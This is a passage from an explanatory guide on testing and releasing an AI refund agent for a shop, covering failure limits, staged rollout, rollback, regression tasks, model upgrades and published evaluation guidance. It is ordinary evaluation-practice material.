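| 95% | Below 0.1% | 6% |

With five failures allowed, the gate nearly always accepts the 99% agent and usually stops the 95% agent. A 97% agent gets through about half the time. If a 97% pass rate isn't good enough for the shop, it would need more trials or a stricter limit, though a stricter limit would block good versions more often. The team should therefore base the limit on the pass rate it wants to accept and the one it wants to stop.

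Rerunning the suite after a failure weakens the gate. If the developers may try three times and release after any pass, the 95% agent passes 18% of the time and the 97% agent 83% of the time. The first complete run should count unless a fault outside the agent, such as a server failure that appears in the logs, affected some trials. In that case, the team repeats only those trials and records that it did so.

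These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning one failure doesn't make another more likely. The tasks don't have to be equally hard. An agent that always passes 38 tasks and passes the other two 80% of the time still averages 99%. It gets a perfect score 11% of the time and fails at most five trials 99% of the time, which is close to the figures above.

Failures with a shared cause matter much more. If the test payment tool stops responding for a few minutes, it could cause six trials to fail at once and block a good version. A new version might also misunderstand one kind of request in every trial. If that affects only one task, the agent fails all five trials of that task but stays within the limit of five failures in total.

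The limit for each task covers that case. It causes few false alarms, because an agent that passes every task 99% of the time would break the limit in about one full run in 2,500. The limit will always catch a task that fails every time, but it would miss a drop to a 50% pass rate half the time, which is one reason for the clerks to read every failure.

### Rules with no allowance

A payment to a stranger is unacceptable even if it is one of the five permitted failures and the other 195 results are successes. The shop therefore counts violations of its most important rules separately, across both suites.

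It also counts attempts that the payment service blocked. A refused request for $480 shows that the limit works, but also that the agent tried to overpay. According to National Law Review, the voluntary incident practices from NIST and two other US agencies define a similar category, the near-miss, as an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

After a violation, the team has to find the cause, fix it and start a new full run. If the grader was wrong and the agent did check the customer's identity, the team fixes the grader and regrades every trial, but leaves the gate unchanged.

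If 200 trials produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so the gate doesn't replace the limits in the payment service.

### Releasing in stages and going back

Many companies try an agent on their own employees first. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines deployed agents through 20 case studies and a survey. The teams interviewed started internally because mistakes did less harm there and someone could step in. Six of the teams let their agents only read data. In one case, the agent diagnoses faults in a computer system and proposes a plan, and engineers carry it out.

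The shop's clerks can provide a similar first stage. For a week, the agent prepares each refund and a clerk approves or rejects it. To keep the clerks from approving out of habit, the shop can ask them to decide some cases before they see the agent's proposal. Each stage also needs a minimum number of requests, because the shop would learn very little from a dozen refunds in a quiet week. Refund amounts that require a clerk's approval still require it at every stage.

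When the agent starts making payments on its own, the shop should randomly select the 5% of requests that the agent handles. If the developers pick the easy ones, the results won't show how the agent will do on the rest.

Random selection matters for monitoring too. Pan and colleagues describe teams in which a model judge rates its confidence in each of the agent's responses. Experts then review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others. The shop most needs the random sample, because it can reveal mistakes that the judge marked correct with high confidence. It also gives a fair estimate of how often the agent is wrong, which complaints can't provide. Anthropic notes that monitoring shows how real users behave, but the data are noisy and come without correct answers. The clerks' audit provides those answers for 50 decisions a week.

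Anthropic's guide doesn't cover overrides or rollback, so the shop has to take both from ordinary software practice. Rolling back means restoring the whole previous set-up, including the instructions, tools and harness as well as the model. New requests go to the old version at once. Clerks take over the conversations already in progress, because the old version might misread notes that the new one left half finished. The team should practise the rollback before the release, with a few conversations open.

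Sometimes the shop can't go back to the old model because the provider has withdrawn it. The clerks then have to handle the requests themselves, and the shop should know beforehand how many they can manage in a day.

Stopping a release should be easier than resuming it. Anyone on duty at the shop can roll back without permission, but only the head of customer service can resume the release. This fits the US agencies' advice to start or resume only once leadership is satisfied with the risk.

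### From an incident to a task

Suppose that a customer's refund is waiting in the shop's holding period when she writes again to ask where her money is. The agent looks for a completed refund, finds none, and pays her a second time. The team can turn this illustrative incident into a task as follows:

1. Save the transcript, the configuration and the state of the database before anyone changes them.
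2. Rebuild that state in the test database with an invented customer, including the pending payment.
3. Write the criteria. The agent must not issue a second refund, and it must tell her when the first one will arrive.
4. Run the live version on the new task 20 times. If it never repeats the mistake, the task may be missing whatever caused it.
5. Repair the agent, check that it passes, and run the full suite.
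6. Add the task together with a counterpart in which the first payment has bounced and a second one is correct.

Without the counterpart, the developers might produce an agent that never pays anyone who writes twice. If the agent makes a mistake in only one trial out of twenty, five trials will usually miss it, so the team should run that task more often or reword the message to make the mistake more likely.

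LangChain's developers use their own agents every day and treat every error as a chance to write a test. They also warn that adding hundreds of tests without much thought can give an illusion of progress, because developers adjust the agent until each one passes. At the shop, every incident could lead to another sentence in the agent's instructions. Pan and colleagues found something similar in mature systems, whose instructions had accumulated exceptions and policy rules. Of the 33 systems they had figures for, about 12% had instructions longer than 10,000 tokens.

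If a new incident resembles a task already in the suite, the team should find out why that task didn't catch the problem before adding a similar one.

### Changing the model

Switching to a better model can make an agent perform worse. In the case studies by Pan and colleagues, developers had fitted their instructions, harnesses and tests to one model's behavior, so a newer model could break the agent's workflow. Some teams therefore kept older models running alongside the new ones.

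Suppose the shop's old model often forgot to read the return policy, so a developer wrote "ALWAYS read the policy before you reply". The new model follows this literally, reopens the policy before each message, and runs out of steps on several tasks. Its lower score would be due more to the instruction than to the model.

Graders can be tailored to the old model too. For example, a code check might look for a phrase the old model always used in its confirmations. The model judge also needs new labels from the clerks.

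The tasks are also biased toward the old model's weaknesses, because many of them came from that model's mistakes, which the developers then fixed. The suite may contain nothing that is difficult for the new model. After an upgrade, the shop therefore has more reason than usual to read transcripts and move slowly through the stages of release.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends that evaluators comparing models judge every model's output by the same criteria. Whether they should also give every model the same instructions depends on the question they want to answer, because results from an instruction that suits a model badly are little evidence of what that model could do with a better one.

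The shop has two questions, so it should run three combinations:

- the old model with the current instructions
- the new model with the current instructions
- the new model with instructions adapted to it

Comparing the two models under the current instructions shows whether the shop can switch without other work, and testing the new model with adapted instructions shows whether the switch is worth that work. But if developers adapt the instructions by studying failures on the 40 regression tasks, the score on those tasks will overstate how well the new model performs. The team should keep some tasks that the developers never see and use them for the final comparison. The Network also advises evaluators to record each adjustment, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

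Anthropic says that teams with a good suite can upgrade to a new model in days, while their competitors spend weeks on testing. The claim is believable, but Anthropic sells models and gives no measurements to support it. The time saved depends on the suite testing the new model fairly. Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Its tests gave the model a single attempt at each piece of code and missed the improvement on longer tasks, so Qodo built new ones.

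### Looking after the suite

The suite needs an owner, or nobody will repair it. At the shop, this would be one named developer who reviews new tasks, checks odd results and keeps the procedure up to date. Other people can still write tasks, and Anthropic encourages product managers and salespeople to do so with the help of a coding agent. Two of the shop's refund clerks should confirm the correct result before a new task counts.

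The owner also moves solved tasks out of the capability suite and looks for harder ones in the audits. This should start before the agent passes every task, because once only the hardest tasks remain unsolved, a large gain in ability may raise the score only slightly.

The shop can drop a regression task when it duplicates another or when the policy it tests no longer exists, but not simply because the agent always passes it. If the suite becomes expensive, older tasks can run only on Mondays and before releases.

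The team should record the suite's version number beside each score. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, the customer whose kettle arrived 45 days ago is now due a refund, and the old answer key would fail an agent that follows the new policy. After changing the key, the team should run the live agent again, so that it compares the live and new versions on the same tasks. The team also has to recalculate the failure limit when it adds tasks, because allowing five failures in 250 trials is stricter than allowing five in 200.

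It also helps to record why each task exists. LangChain attaches a short explanation to every test, and a team interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues records why it chose its measures. Without such a note, a developer who joins the shop next year won't know whether a strange task about two mugs is safe to delete.

### What other teams do

Few teams have a routine like this. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and 86 of their 306 survey responses concerned agents in production or pilot use. They report in their abstract that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, but this figure comes from the 31 respondents who answered the question, and they could choose several methods. Among them, 74% used human checks, 52% a model judge and 42% fixed rules. The answers show how widespread human checking is, but not that it was the main method in each case.

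The category also combines experts who assess the agent's work during development with those who approve its actions in daily use. A clerk who approves each refund protects the customer, but she doesn't test whether next week's version of the agent is better.

The other prominent result is that 15 of the 20 case-study teams (75%) worked without a formal benchmark, which the researchers define as a curated set of tasks with expected results. Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which a company randomly splits its real users between two versions and compares the results. The other five built their own sets, four of them from material such as logs and support tickets.

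The main analysis covers only agents that reached users, so it can't show whether teams that skip formal tests succeed more or less often. Many of the participants also came from the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry.

### When A/B tests and experts are enough

Some of these teams had good reasons for not building a suite. One makes voice agents with different tools and dialogue for every client, so a shared set of tasks wouldn't help much. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling examples took months. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns of a wrong decision only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. A suite can also create false confidence if it doesn't resemble real use.

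An A/B test avoids that last problem because it measures what happens to real users. But it is slow, exposes those users to the new version's mistakes, and seldom shows why the two versions perform differently. If the shop compared two versions by customer satisfaction, an agent that refunds everyone would probably win, so the shop would also have to audit the payments in both groups. It would need more than 2,000 requests in each group to have a good chance of noticing a rise in wrongful payments from 1% to 2%.

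Experts can find problems that nobody wrote down, as the clerk did with the leaking kettle. Van der Maden and colleagues defend informal checks for this reason and argue that researchers should help teams systematise them rather than replace them. Informal checks are weaker at finding regressions, because a clerk who tries ten requests after each change may try different ones every time.

The difference between judging by feel and running a suite can be small. One designer in the interviews said she judged a writing assistant by feel, but she gave it the same kind of prompt for different characters, read its lines aloud and entered marks out of ten in a spreadsheet. The similar inputs and recorded scores made her method close to a suite with a human grader.

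The choice between expert review and a test suite should depend on whether a person checks the agent's actions before they take effect. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about half served the company's own employees. Under those conditions, expert review may be enough. Once the shop's agent pays customers by itself, a mistake may go unnoticed until the accountant finds it. The shop can also establish the correct answers easily, so it has a stronger case for a suite than an insurer does. It can run the suite first, then use an A/B test during the staged release to find what the suite missed.

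### What official guidance adds

The closest US guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. Its voluntary practices are meant for companies that use AI systems as well as those that build or test them. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and expects to publish voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers pointed NIST to their findings on agent reliability.

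The International Network's July 2026 document builds on this draft and offers best practice for outside evaluators who run existing tests. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including Singapore, the UK and the US. Much of the document's advice matches what the shop already does, such as comparing automated grades with human judgements on a sample.

But the document's scope excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results. It says many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers elsewhere for the rest, including to work on agent benchmarks and reliability by Zhu, Rabanser and their colleagues. It therefore can't help the shop decide whether to allow no failures or five.

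The Network refers to Singapore's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, for how to link tests to business aims. The Network's example is a hiring tool. One company may want to avoid missing strong candidates, while another may care more about filtering out unqualified ones. The shop likewise has to decide whether it is worse to deny money to customers who are owed it or to give money to customers who aren't. A single limit on failures counts both mistakes equally, so the head of customer service should see the two counts separately before approving a release.

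NIST has since released another draft, AI 200-2, which describes a testing framework called TEVV-Athlon and was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October (NIST, 2026). Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft on testing warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people aim for it. A release gate is vulnerable to this because developers will work on whatever keeps their changes from reaching customers. The shop can watch for the problem by comparing each version's score on the regression suite with the clerks' weekly audit. If the score stays at 99% while the audit finds more wrong decisions, the team should add new tasks from the audit to the suite before it approves another release.
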